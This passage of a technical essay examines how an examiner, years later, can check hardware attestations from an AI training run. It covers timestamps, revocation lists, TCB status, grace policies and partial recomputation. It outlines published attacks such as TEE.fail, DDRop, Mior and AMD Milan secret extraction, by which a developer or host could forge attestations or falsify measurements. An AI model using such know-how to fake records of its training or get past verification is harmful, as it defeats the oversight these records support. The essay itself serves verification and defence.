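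t = the earlier of the revocation date and the invalidity date

Intel's published profile specifies the header fields of all three revocation lists but has only a placeholder for the revoked certificates, so it doesn't show whether entries include an invalidity date or a reason. The standard formats for AMD's revocation list and NVIDIA's OCSP replies also require a revocation date and leave the invalidity date optional. An examiner can therefore count on finding only the revocation date, and may have to get the date of a theft from security advisories or published research. During the run, the developer can check the entries in its stored lists and ask the vendor what the dates mean.

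### Checking one Intel quote from the example run

At checkpoint 225, on 10 December 2025, each server signs a quote. To check one of them on 1 June 2033, the examiner makes these assumptions:

- The server's PCK certificate is valid from 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2032.
- The certificate of the Platform CA, which issued it, is valid from 21 May 2018 to 21 May 2033.
- Each of Intel's revocation lists gives its next update as 30 days after issue, and the developer timestamped each stored list on the day of issue.
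- The policy uses the shell model and treats P-256 signatures as reliable until 30 June 2026. That date is a guess, because the weaknesses that AI companies reported in 2026 are still secret and may not affect P-256.

The examiner first confirms that every signature is correct, from the quote up to Intel's root. The attestation key has no X.509 certificate of its own, so it has no expiry date and can't appear on a revocation list. The examiner has to use the PCK certificate's expiry date and revocation status instead, which departs slightly from ETSI's procedure.

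An ordinary check on 1 June 2033 gives INDETERMINATE because the PCK certificate has expired. The examiner then validates the archive's timestamps from the newest to the oldest. They show that the quote and its certificates existed by 12:01:43 on 10 December 2025. All the certificates were in date together between 1 October 2025 and 1 October 2032, so the chain passes the first step. The control time then moves as follows:

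| Object | What the examiner finds | Control time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's root certificate | In date, but the policy trusts P-256 only until 30 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
| Platform CA certificate | Not on the root's revocation list of 16 February 2026, but that list is over four months old by 30 June | 16 February 2026 |
| PCK certificate | Not on the Platform CA's list of 9 February 2026, which is only a week old on 16 February | 16 February 2026 |

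ETSI's procedure normally starts from today's date and assumes that the root is still trustworthy. If the root became unreliable on a known date, the procedure can start from that date instead. ETSI calls this case "very exotic", but it seems more plausible for Intel's root after the warnings of December 2026.

The quote existed on 10 December 2025, before 16 February 2026 and within the PCK certificate's validity period. The result is TOTAL-PASSED, and the examiner can accept that a key that was valid at the time signed the quote.

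This result depends on revocation lists from February 2026, which can't include a revocation from 2030. ETSI's procedure uses the revocation data it receives and leaves the calling program to request more, so a dishonest developer could withhold a later list. The examiner should look for a list issued in September 2032, shortly before the PCK certificate expired, and preferably get it from someone other than the developer. If Intel still signed its lists with P-256 in 2032, the examiner would also need other evidence that the list was genuine.

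If the later list shows a revocation dated 2030, the quote still passes. If the revocation is dated 1 November 2025, the result is TOTAL-FAILED, because the quote contains a public random value from 10 December, which proves that the hardware signed after the revocation. Without that value, the signature could have been older than its timestamp, and the result would be INDETERMINATE.

If an examiner replaces a lost VCEK certificate with one that AMD issues in 2033, the same rules give TOTAL-FAILED for a signature timestamped in 2025, even though the chip's key hasn't changed. The signature fails because the timestamp proves that it is older than the new certificate.

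The procedure's rule for certificates on hold is more useful for NVIDIA's manifests. An ordinary check returns INDETERMINATE, with a suggestion to try again later. If a timestamp proves that the signature existed before the hold began, the examiner can continue with the other checks.

### Where the comparison with document signatures breaks down

Expiry carries over well from documents to attestations, because a timestamp from before the expiry date settles the matter for both.

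Later key theft carries over too, with one complication. Let c be the earliest date on which a thief could have had the key. A signature is safe from that thief if

g < c

People who sign contracts usually want to protect their keys and report a theft. An attestation key, however, is inside a server that belongs to the developer or its cloud provider. The developer may be the party under examination, and it would have no reason to report extracting a key from its own server. The vendor's revocation date may therefore be a poor guide to c, and the examiner may have to estimate c from published research on attacks on that hardware.

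The way signature standards treat revocation doesn't carry over to TCB status, although TCB Info somewhat resembles a revocation list, with its regular editions and changing statuses. The quote of 10 December 2025 isn't safe just because it predates Intel's disclosure of the TDX module flaws on 10 February 2026, since the servers were already running the flawed module in December.

ETSI's procedure checks whether the right party controlled the signing key, but a flaw in the TDX module can exist without any key being compromised. If a hostile host had used the flaw to falsify a measurement, the Quoting Enclave would have signed the false measurement with its genuine key. The certificates, revocation lists and timestamps would all pass, so the examiner could prove when the measurement was signed but could not tell from these checks that it was false.

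Choosing a different date for c can't fix the rule g < c. If c is the day Intel released the flawed module, no attestation from a server running that module can be early enough. The date someone first learned to exploit the flaw would be a better choice, but it is usually unknown. Public disclosure shows only that some people knew of the flaw by then. An attestation from well before disclosure is less likely to be false, because fewer people could have attacked the server, but a timestamp can't prove that the attestation is true.

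Moving the validation time back can even hide the problem. When a revocation list from 2030 gives a compromise date in 2025, the examiner uses later knowledge to judge an earlier signature. But checking the December quote against that month's TCB Info uses only what was known then, so the servers are rated UpToDate.

ETSI's procedure can still authenticate the TCB Info file. Intel's signing certificate was valid in December 2025, and the developer timestamped the file, so the examiner can accept that Intel published that status. This doesn't establish that the status was warranted. ETSI notes that a technically valid signature isn't necessarily useful for a particular purpose, and it leaves legal validity outside the standard.

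Proving who signed a contract often settles most of the dispute, because the signature commits the signer to the terms. A processor's signature creates no such commitment, so it is useful only if the measurements it covers are true.

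## Flaws and stolen keys discovered after the run

By June 2033, the examiner will probably know of stolen keys and hardware flaws that nobody had published during the run. Their effect on an old attestation depends on what happened. A thief may have taken the signing key after the attestation was dated. Or the thief may have had the key before then, in which case the attestation could be a forgery with a genuine date. Alternatively, the key may never have left the hardware, but a flaw may have let someone make it sign false measurements.

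A timestamp rules out forgery with a stolen key only if the key was stolen after the timestamp was made. Otherwise the examiner has to ask who controlled the server during the run and who could have known how to attack it.

### A key stolen after the attestation was dated

Suppose the example servers belonged to a cloud provider that sold them in 2029, and a buyer extracted the PCK from one of them. The buyer could then sign attestations in that server's name with any measurements and checkpoint hash. The attestation of 10 December 2025 would still be good evidence, because its timestamp token shows it existed more than three years before the buyer had the server.

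The rule g < c compares g, the time by which the attestation provably existed, with c, the earliest date on which a thief could have had the key. The token gives g but not c. Here the examiner would get c from the provider's records, which show that the server stayed in its data centre until the sale.

If the developer never obtained a token, the examiner can't tell a genuine attestation from one that the buyer signed in 2030 with an old date in its record. Adding a timestamp in 2033 can't fix this.

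### TEE.fail and the revocation of November 2025

On 28 October 2025, six days before the example run began, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, report extracting a PCK from a TDX server whose status was UpToDate, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With that key they could sign any SGX or TDX attestation. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own while running GPU work without protection. In the example archive, the CPU's signature covers a hash of the GPU evidence, but a forger who can produce that signature can attach genuine evidence from a GPU in another computer.

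The attack requires physical access to the server. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), it extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 processors, including those in the example. Intel still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD took the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, declining to release fixes for another physical attack. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't solve the problem. The examiner therefore shouldn't expect a TCB recovery that marks vulnerable servers as out of date.

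Intel could still revoke individual keys. The researchers had set up a bot that produced forged attestations with a genuine key, and in November Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject the forgeries. Intel told verifiers to use a list obtained after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, and warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot contained an older, cached list and would still accept the forgeries.

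An archived revocation list can be out of date, like any cached copy. Suppose a dishonest developer got an attestation from the bot on 5 November 2025, timestamped it, and stored that day's revocation list. In 2033, the list would still have a valid Intel signature and a genuine date, and the forgery would pass a check against it. The examiner therefore needs later lists as well as the archived ones, preferably from someone other than the developer. An honest developer can help by downloading and timestamping new lists until the PCK certificates expire.

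Even a later list may not be enough. If Intel dated the revocation 9 November, ETSI's procedure would accept the forgery, which is timestamped four days earlier. The researchers had the key by 28 October at the latest, so the examiner has to take c from their publication instead of the revocation date. Counting the distinct keys is simpler and may also help, because the bot used one key and the example archive should contain certificates for 128 servers.

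Intel can revoke a stolen key only if it learns of the theft, and it asks anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine key to report it.

### A key that may have been stolen before

The research was public before the first day of the run in the example. If the developer owned the servers, it also had physical access to them throughout the run. In that case, the developer could have extracted the keys in November 2025, trained the model on other data outside any confidential virtual machine, and signed false attestations every four hours. The timestamps, log entries, certificates and TCB status would all have looked normal.

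The timestamps would still limit what the developer could do later. Each false attestation contains a checkpoint's hash, so the developer must have had the checkpoint, or at least the hash, by the date of the token. If the examiner receives a matching checkpoint, they can conclude that it existed in December 2025, whoever signed the attestation. That might be enough to defend a developer accused of copying a model that a competitor released in 2027. But the examiner would still have to trust the developer's account of which program and training data were used.

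TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. At that rate, a forger would need 32 hours to extract keys from all 128 servers, not counting preparation. A developer with its own data centre could do this easily, but an outsider would need repeated or prolonged access without anyone noticing. However, a forger may not need all 128 keys. Each server hashes its own part of the model, so one stolen key could be enough to hide a change to one part.

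A developer that rented the servers is in a better position. The essay describes guards, biometric access controls and constant surveillance at large cloud data centres, and argues that an attack with added hardware would involve several people and be hard to hide. To suspect the developer of such an attack, the examiner would have to suppose that someone inside the provider helped. The provider could have attacked the servers itself, but it would usually have less reason than the developer to falsify a training record.

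This argument depends on knowing where the servers were, which the attestation doesn't show. The essay points out that a TDX attestation from Google's cloud contains no Google signature tying the processor to its buildings. Intel has published a format, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular machine, but the tools for it weren't yet available when the essay appeared. Even with them, the developer would have needed to archive the statement during the run, because resetting the server to its factory state gives it a new identity and invalidates the old statement.

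Archives that rely on a TPM have a related weakness. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists a flaw in the TPM reference code that could let a privileged local attacker falsify attestation keys. In a design like Keylime's, the log would show when the registrar accepted a falsified key, but not whether the key had ever been inside a TPM.

### The secret behind every AMD firmware version

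AMD's versioned keys form a hash chain, so a thief who steals one can't compute the keys for newer firmware. Updating the firmware therefore normally restores confidence in new reports.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the secret at the top of this chain from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They used only software. In simplified form, with one firmware component, S for the secret and H^n for a hash function applied n times, the key for version v is

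K_v = H^(255−v)(S)

Version numbers run from 0 to 255. A thief who has S can compute the key for any of them, hashing 231 times for version 24 and 230 times for version 25, so no update can shut the thief out. S is also fixed in the chip, so the owner can't replace it the way a website's owner would replace a stolen key.

Reports from before the theft are affected too, unless they have a date. The thief can compute the keys for old firmware versions and sign a report that appears to come from 2023. AMD's server issues certificates for old versions on request, so the forgery can have a genuine certificate. AMD's provider-specific key, the VLEK, doesn't prevent this, because according to Shen and Qin it reaches the chip through a channel that depends on the VCEK.

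A timestamp preserves a Milan report's value as evidence only if the examiner can show that nobody had extracted the secret before the report was timestamped, which is difficult. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of their attack on 6 January 2026 and about the second on 8 April, but the first part exploits a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. They also cite a physical attack, published in 2021, that could extract these secrets from several generations of AMD processors, including Milan. The owner of a Milan server could therefore have had the secret for years. If the owner is also the developer under examination, a 2024 timestamp proves little more than that the report's contents existed then.

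Shen and Qin reproduce AMD's reply of 29 April 2026, in which an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket" because the attack depends on an earlier flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (12 May 2026) describes the first part as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that isn't possible on newer firmware.

A server running current firmware may well resist the attack, but the examiner needs to know whether someone had already taken the secret. Shen and Qin assume an attacker who controls the server and can reinstall older firmware. The versioned keys were supposed to make such a rollback harmless. But someone who has taken the secret can then install the latest firmware, and a report that shows the latest version won't reveal the theft.

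The experiments used EPYC 7413 processors, and the paper's claim covers only the Milan generation. An examiner would need further evidence to extend it to later generations.

### Genuine keys that sign false measurements

A latent flaw can produce a false attestation without any theft, so there is no stolen key to revoke and the rule g < c doesn't help.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a flaw of this kind in TDX. Someone with brief physical access to a server could make TDX sign a false launch measurement, so a virtual machine containing a back door could pass as an approved one. The attacker has to install a device whose parts cost about $159, and the rest of the attack needs only software. The paper lists technicians, contractors, people who handle hardware in transit, and authorities with legal powers among those who might get access. In the example run,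 a developer with its own servers could have used the flaw to give a different training program the MRTD of the published one.

Researchers disclosed DDRop in September 2026, seven months after the run ended. That counts somewhat in the developer's favour, because a forger would have had to discover the flaw independently or hear of it privately. The developer can't make the same argument about TEE.fail, which was public before the run began. Even for attestations from earlier in 2025, some people already knew of that flaw. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the researchers who found it had told Intel in April, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August.

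A similar flaw in AMD's processors can be exploited without an added interposer. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that lets a malicious host change a virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS and have a device such as a graphics card in the server. Unlike a customer who rents a virtual machine, the operator of a training server has all of these. The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor and think two earlier generations may also be affected.

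Not every flaw in a confidential virtual machine threatens the training record. Skyfall, which became public in the same week as Mior, lets a host read protected data but not change it. In the example run, leaked weights would be a serious loss to the developer but wouldn't make its account of the training less credible. A leaked signing key would, because an attacker could use it to forge records.

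### A flaw whose fix appears in the attestation

AMD published security bulletin AMD-SB-3019 on 3 February 2025 after Google researchers reported a flaw in how its processors check microcode updates. A local administrator could load malicious microcode and defeat the protection of a confidential virtual machine. AMD rated the flaw high severity.

The fix includes a microcode update and, on some processors, new SEV firmware that lets a virtual machine confirm the fix from its attestation report. The SNP firmware component must have a security version of at least 24 on the EPYC 7003 series, which includes Milan, and at least 23 on the EPYC 9004 series. AMD had sent these fixes to server makers in mid-December 2024, about seven weeks before it published the bulletin.

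On an EPYC 9004 server, an examiner can use this number to rule out the microcode flaw at the time of the report, assuming no other flaw let someone falsify the report. On a Milan server, the number is much weaker evidence, because anyone with that chip's secret could sign a report that shows version 24 whether or not the server had the fix.

The operator had to restart the server to make the fix visible in attestation, so a virtual machine from before the update couldn't keep running afterward. This avoids one problem with replacing Intel's TDX module at runtime, which is that the virtual machine's memory carries over. But a training program usually resumes from a checkpoint, so if the host changed the weights before the restart, the program would load the changed weights on the repaired server.

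The examiner also needs the latest edition of the bulletin. AMD added Zen 5 processors to the affected products on 7 April 2025, two months after first publication. Someone who archived only the February edition would find no warning about Zen 5 servers, even though they already had the flaw.

### How long fixes took to reach machines

A published fix doesn't protect a server until its operator installs it. For many older SGX machines, operators first had to wait for the mainboard manufacturer to issue a BIOS update. In *SoK*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues measured this delay by analysing BIOS files from six manufacturers. Of the about 173,000 microcode updates they found, roughly 5,300 were the first to fix a known SGX flaw that undermined attestation on a particular product.

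| Measure | Days |
|---|---|
| Median time from disclosure to fix, HP | 25 |
| Median across the manufacturers | 52 |
| Median time from disclosure to fix, Lenovo | 125 |

These figures are probably too low for the machines people used. The researchers assumed that every product that could get a fix had one by the end of the survey, and they measured when a fix became available to download, not when anyone installed it. They also had to rely on the manufacturers' upload dates. The figures aren't a forecast for a modern data centre, because the data are historical and cover many PCs, and Intel has since let operating systems raise a machine's security version at runtime on newer platforms. But Intel has still required BIOS updates for some recoveries, including number 20, so an examiner shouldn't assume that a server had a fix on the day of disclosure.

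Attestation could also lag behind public knowledge of a flaw. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* gives the dates for a flaw called ÆPIC Leak. Its discoverers told Intel on 5 December 2021 and the public on 9 August 2022. Intel planned to mark unpatched machines as out of date by March 2023, then moved the first round forward to 29 November 2022. Few people knew of the flaw for the first 247 days, but for the next 112 days anyone could read about it and get code for the attack while vulnerable machines still received the best status. Some popular servers and desktops were not covered until January 2023.

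An examiner should be most cautious about attestations from those 112 days, because attackers had the instructions and the verifier gave no warning. An attack was also possible during the earlier 247 days, though the opportunity was narrower.

Secret Network, a blockchain, kept a shared decryption key inside SGX on every participating computer. The researchers extracted the key from a vulnerable machine of their own. The network stopped new registrations on 4 October 2022, but nobody could establish whether others had extracted the key before then. Its developers estimated that 4% of registered computers were potentially vulnerable, but that estimate left out anyone who had deliberately avoided leaving a registration. Similarly, finding no sign of an attack in an archive is only weak evidence that none occurred if the attacker could have avoided leaving a trace.

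There is a similar interval with Mior. The Hacker News reports that AMD's SEV firmware fix dates from 12 August 2026, but that AMD did not plan to give server makers the platform firmware until December, the month after the attack became public.

### What survives each discovery

A flaw in the verifier does the least damage if the developer kept the raw evidence. The error in Intel's verification library, for example, affected versions 1.14 to 1.23, so an examiner can repeat the check with version 1.24 or later.

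For the other discoveries, the surviving claim depends on the date and on who had access to the server. The AMD rows apply to a similar run on AMD servers.

| Event | Evidence date | Surviving claim |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer extracts a PCK from a server sold in 2029 | Token from 10 December 2025 | The full attestation, if nobody could have taken the key before the sale |
| Same theft | No token | Nothing that depends on that server's signature |
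| Forgery from the TEE.fail bot | Token from 5 November 2025 | The data in it existed by then |
| TEE.fail, developer owned the servers | Token from 10 December 2025 | The checkpoint existed by then, but its origin rests on the developer's word |
| TEE.fail, servers in a provider's guarded data centre | Token from 10 December 2025 | The full attestation is credible if the provider confirms the location and nobody there helped |
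| Someone could have extracted a Milan chip's secret | Token from after that became possible | The data existed by then, but the signature doesn't establish the firmware version or measurements |
| AMD-SB-3019, EPYC 9004 server | Token for a report with SNP version 23 or higher | The server had the fix, though earlier weights need separate support |
| DDRop or Mior | Token from before disclosure | The data existed by then, and the measurements are more credible if the operator had no motive to falsify them |

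Several rows can apply to the same attestation, and a good result in one doesn't cancel a bad result in another. If the developer owned the example servers, showing that they had every TDX module fix wouldn't rule out that the developer had extracted their keys. The examiner would need evidence from outside the machines.

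## Judging the same evidence again with later knowledge

An examiner who checks the attestation of 10 December 2025 in June 2033 may reach the opposite verdict from the one reached at the time, so each verdict needs a record of what went into it. As a function, an appraisal is

V = A(E, D, K, P)

Here E is the evidence, D is the evidence date, K is the knowledge date and P is the policy. A re-appraisal keeps E the same and changes K, P or both. D changes only if someone finds better proof of the date.

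Setting K to 10 December 2025 shows the examiner whether the developer met the standard of the time, while setting it to 1 June 2033 shows whether to believe the developer's account now. A regulator considering a fine needs the 2025 verdict, because the developer couldn't have installed a fix that didn't exist. Accident investigators who want to know which data trained the model need the 2033 verdict, because a hidden flaw could have made the record false even if nobody was at fault. A developer may also fail the 2025 check because it ignored a required fix, yet its account of the training may still be credible in 2033 if the flaw could only leak data.

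If the examiner replaces the developer's 2025 policy with a stricter one and also uses newer status data, either change could explain a different verdict. The examiner can tell which one mattered by changing one input at a time.

"The standard of the time" also has to mean a particular policy, because there was no common one. Under the old EPID scheme, Intel set a single grace period for everyone, although some software vendors wanted a longer one, a shorter one or none. In the current system, each relying party sets its own. A developer that logged its policy before the run can show which standard it had adopted, and the examiner can then judge whether it was reasonable.

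### Setting the dates in Intel's verification library

The main function in Intel's verification library takes an attestation, a set of collateral and a checking date. The caller chooses the date, which can come from a trusted clock or be fixed in the program. The library compares this date with the expiry date of each certificate and the next-update dates of the revocation lists and status files, and reports any expiry without returning an error.

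The checking date affects only the expiry test. It doesn't set the knowledge date, because the statuses come from the collateral, which the library tries to fetch if the caller supplies none. An examiner who sets the checking date to 10 December 2025 but forgets to supply the archived files could get a verdict based on 2033 status data. The library wouldn't report any expiry, because files from 2033 expire long after December 2025. The mistake is easy to catch, because the library can return the earliest and latest issue dates of the collateral. For an appraisal with 2025 knowledge, the latest issue date shouldn't be later than K.

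Another verifier, *dcap-qvl 0.3.0*, also lets the caller set the time, but it stops with an error if the TCB Info had expired by then. An examiner who supplies the December files should pass this check with a December time but will fail it with the 2033 time.

Intel's library returns further details for callers who want to apply their own policy:

- The evaluation data number is the lower of the two if the TCB Info and the Quoting Enclave's identity have different ones.
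- The TCB level date means, according to Intel, that the server has the fixes for every relevant advisory released on or before it.
- The numbers of the revocation lists show whether the caller used old lists.
- The advisory list names published flaws that may affect the server.

The manual is inconsistent about servers whose TCB level date equals an advisory's release date. It states in one place that such a server has the fix and in another that it "may be vulnerable". An examiner who finds equal dates should check the version numbers in the attestation.

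Intel also limits what a caller's own policy may override. "OutOfDate" is a non-terminal result, so the caller can analyse it further. An invalid signature and a "Revoked" status are terminal, and Intel tells callers not to apply an alternative policy to them or to any check that ends in an error. A revoked PCK certificate causes such an error. If Intel revoked the certificate in 2030, running the library with the 2033 revocation list will produce an error, even though the attestation might pass the past-date signature check. The examiner can run the library with a revocation list from 2025 or 2026 and judge the later revocation separately.

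If Intel has retired the processor by 2033, an appraisal using that year's knowledge would be better based on the last file from before the retirement, along with the advisories and research published since. Intel's newest file won't help in that case.

### Why old checks need a second run

Version 1.24 of Intel's library corrected the error that left advisories about the TDX module out of the results. In a forum post about number 20, Intel names three advisories that could be missing: INTEL-SA-01192, INTEL-SA-01245 and INTEL-SA-01312. Until the new version was ready, Intel repeated them in another part of the TCB Info. This workaround helped in some cases:

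| What was out of date | Advisory list without the workaround | Advisory list with the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Correct | Correct |
| Only the TDX module | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Everything except the TDX module | Correct | Some advisories repeated |
| The TDX module and other parts | Incomplete | Correct |

After 10 February 2026, the example servers lacked only the new TDX module, which is the situation in the second row. If the developer was still using an older version of the library, its results from those days probably contain an incomplete list.

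A policy that accepts only "UpToDate" would still have produced the right result, because the error affected only the advisory list. But some policies accept outdated servers unless a particular advisory applies to them. In its documentation for Trust Authority, a verification service, Intel recommends checking the status, then the TCB date, then the advisories. With the faulty library, a server could have passed the advisory check because the advisory was missing from the list.

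An examiner should therefore repeat the old checks with version 1.24 or later, keeping the evidence, collateral and policy unchanged, so that any difference in the verdict must come from the software. The verifier's version is another input to A, and the developer should record it with each verdict.

### Grace periods in the appraisal engine

The verification library reports a server's condition. A separate program, the appraisal engine, compares that report with a written policy. Intel (2024) describes the engine in a developer guide that includes several sample policies. A policy lists the acceptable statuses and can set limits on outdated servers, such as a minimum TCB date, a minimum evaluation data number or a list of advisories that rule a server out. The caller sets the checking date here too.

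The engine has two kinds of grace period. One allows expired collateral for a certain time after its expiry date. The other allows an outdated platform, provided that

TCB date + grace period ≥ checking date

The platform grace period starts on the server's TCB date, not on the day Intel disclosed the missing fix. Suppose the example servers' TCB date is 12 August 2025, when Intel released number 20. The 120-day grace period in Intel's sample policy would have ended on 10 December, so the operator would have had no time to install the fix when number 21 appeared on 10 February. As Intel words the rule, it doesn't exempt servers that are up to date. To give the operator 14 days after the February disclosure, the policy would need a grace period of 182 + 14 = 196 days, or 16,934,400 seconds, and the next recovery would need a different grace period.

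The sample policies also contain mistakes. One is described in the text above it as rejecting servers affected by INTEL-SA-00078, but it lists INTEL-SA-00617. It also accepts the status "OutOfDate" but sets the platform grace period to zero, which no server can satisfy once its TCB date has passed. A developer who adapts these samples should test them on attestations with known results.

If the caller supplies no platform policy, the engine looks for one on a cache server, and if it finds none, it applies a strict built-in policy. As with collateral, an examiner who forgets to supply the archived policy may get a verdict based on a different one.

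The engine's output is a good record of a re-appraisal. It can include the checking date, the collateral, and the policy's signing key and signature. Intel provides a function that checks whether the output belongs to a given attestation and set of policies. The output doesn't include the evidence date, because the engine doesn't process timestamp tokens, so the developer or examiner has to store the tokens with the output.

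### Keylime's "what if" replays

Both of Intel's tools handle one attestation at a time. In a 2023 article on Keylime, Red Hat proposes "what if" replays of a whole archive. For example, an operator could check whether the machines would have passed under a stricter policy and, if not, what percentage would have. The operator could also find out when a machine was first and last exposed to a flaw that became public later, and how long fixes took to install on average.

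Red Hat described these replays as a future use needing only trivial changes to the software. For the example run, suppose the operator installed the new TDX module on every server at noon on 16 February 2026. The six-day delay in installing the fix is relevant to whether the operator was careful. But the servers were exposed to the flaws from the first day of the run, for about 105 of its 116 days, which matters more to an examiner deciding whether to believe the record.

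### Should the original verdict stand?

One could argue that a verdict reached properly in 2025 should remain in force, because this gives developers certainty and avoids blaming them for flaws they couldn't have known about. Red Hat's design partly fits this position, because a replay with the original policy should reproduce the original verdict. But Red Hat doesn't argue that this verdict should be final, and its "what if" replays would make little sense if it were.

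The argument for keeping the original verdict is convincing when the question is about compliance, but it fails when the question is what happened, because a host can exploit a flaw before anyone discloses it. A rule that kept the original verdict would also favour developers who chose lenient status data at the time.

Imamura takes a much stricter position. If a vulnerability leads to a TCB recovery and the vendor revokes the affected TCB version, a certificate issued under that version fails verification. The developer must rerun the computation on a repaired platform to get a new one. These certificates are attestations about software builds and audits, which the developer issues once and reuses for many deployments. The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to estimate how likely an attack was, and the new certificate doesn't depend on the old platform.

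Whether the rule covers the December attestation depends on what counts as revoked. Under number 21, its status is "OutOfDate", which Intel's library lets callers analyse further, rather than "Revoked", which is final. If every outdated TCB counted as revoked, a flaw that could only leak data would void an attestation, just as a flaw that let the host forge it would.

The remaining position is to grade the attestation by how relevant each flaw is and how easily someone could have exploited it. Suppose an honest run would certainly have produced the attestation, and let f be the probability that a dishonest developer would have produced the same one. The attestation then multiplies the odds that the account is true by

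1 / f

If f is 0.001, the odds rise by a factor of 1,000, but if a flaw raises f to 0.5, they only double. These values are invented, and nobody can measure f for a real developer, but the formula shows why the same flaw can ruin one developer's attestation and barely affect another's. A flaw that requires control of the hypervisor raises f considerably for a developer who ran the hypervisor, but very little for one who rented virtual machines from an unrelated provider.

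The main weakness of grading is that it requires judgement. Two examiners may disagree, and a developer has an incentive to argue that a flaw was irrelevant. Public descriptions can also be misleading. Intel's table of recoveries labels the two advisories behind number 21 as an out-of-bounds read (INTEL-SA-01397) and an out-of-bounds write (INTEL-SA-01314). A read sounds like a leak that couldn't alter the training record, but the February disclosures also included the race condition that could help a hostile hypervisor. An examiner should read the full advisories, and should set the grading rules before seeing which attestations those rules would weaken.

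Grading is the best of the three approaches for deciding whether to believe a training record. The original verdict is still the right one for judging the developer's conduct, and Imamura's rule works well when the computation takes few resources to repeat.

### Why a training run is hard to repeat

Rebuilding a program usually takes minutes or hours. If the build is reproducible, the new program has the same measurement as the old one, so, as Imamura points out, the developer needs only a new certificate and can leave the deployed program in place. Otherwise, the measurement may change, and the developer has to deploy the program again.

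Repeating the example run would take 1,024 GPUs for 2,784 hours, or about 2.85 million GPU-hours, and would probably produce a different model. Computers round floating-point arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. GPUs don't always add in the same order, and the differences grow over four months of training. The final checkpoint would have a different hash, and its attestation would describe a new model, not the one people have been using since 2026.

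The second run might have the same problem. Based on the recent recoveries, there is a roughly 50% chance that a new number appears during a run of this length. If every recovery during a run forced the developer to start again, it would need about two attempts on average to finish one, and the next recovery could void that run too.

### Recomputing parts of the run

An examiner can repeat parts of the training instead. The example run has 696 four-hour segments between checkpoints. To test a segment, the examiner loads the starting checkpoint, trains for the same number of steps with the recorded program and data, and compares the result with the ending checkpoint. The examiner can do this on any machine they trust, so the test doesn't depend on the original processors or their signatures. A match shows that the recorded program and data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not where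 or when the training took place.

If a developer falsified m of the N segments and the examiner tests k random ones, the chance of testing at least one false segment is approximately

1 − (1 − m/N)^k

Testing 20 segments takes 80 hours on the full set of GPUs, about 3% of the original computation. If the developer falsified 70 segments, the chance of catching at least one is about 88%. If it falsified only one, for instance to insert a back door, the chance is about 3%. If all 20 pass, that is therefore good evidence against a wholly different training run, but the test would probably miss a brief intervention.

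Rounding differences are a problem here too, because they keep the two checkpoints from matching exactly. The examiner has to allow some difference, and a skilled cheat might hide a small change within it. Differences have less time to grow over four hours than over four months, which is a reason to keep the segments short.

The developer has to prepare for these tests during the run. Each saved checkpoint must include the optimizer's internal values and the position in the training data, because the program can't resume correctly from the weights alone. The developer also can't keep every checkpoint. After logging the hash of a new checkpoint, it can use a value from a public randomness beacon to decide whether to keep that checkpoint and the one before it. This way, it can't know which segments an examiner will be able to test until it has committed to them. At 500 gigabytes per checkpoint,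 keeping 20 pairs takes 20 terabytes, while keeping every checkpoint would take 348 terabytes.

### Proof of where the servers stood

Evidence of a server's location can help against attacks that need physical access. Imamura recommends running builds and audits on servers owned by a party with no reason to attack either side, and considers cloud providers natural candidates.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a second signature to the attestation to show whose building the server was in. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its servers. A confidential virtual machine supplies a TDX attestation and a statement signed by the TPM, both containing measurements of the same start-up process. For example, one TDX register and several TPM registers cover the operating system kernel. The verifier compares the measurements to establish that both statements come from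 the same physical server.

A developer that extracted a PCK from a server in its own laboratory could forge a TDX attestation with that key alone, but it would also need a matching statement from a TPM that the provider had certified. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype in Google's cloud on bare-metal TDX servers, where the customer rents the whole machine. This setup also measures the hypervisor, which could help with the February flaws. If the records show that the host ran an unmodified, well-known hypervisor, the examiner has less reason to suspect that the hypervisor attacked the TDX module.

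The method depends on the provider's honesty. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. This argument doesn't apply to a developer with its own data centre, because that developer would be certifying its own TPMs. The method also doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which has no equivalent of the TDX runtime registers. The developer also has to collect the TPM statements during the run.

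### A sample policy

This hypothetical policy gives one verdict based on the knowledge of the time and one based on later knowledge:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Evidence date | A public random value and a timestamp must fix the time of signing to within a day |
| Status data for the verdict of the time | The newest TCB Info on offer when the server signed |
| Acceptable status | UpToDate, or OutOfDate for up to 14 days after Intel disclosed the missing fix |
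| Reasons to reject the attestation at any knowledge date | An invalid signature, the status Revoked, or proof that a thief had the key before the server signed |
| Flaws for the later verdict | All published flaws that could have falsified a measurement or exposed the signing key |
| Overall grade | The lowest grade for any one flaw |

The grade for each flaw depends on whether it was public when the server signed, and whether the developer had the access that an attack requires:

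| | Developer lacked the access | Developer had the access |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw not yet public | Strong | Fair |
| Flaw already public | Fair | Weak |

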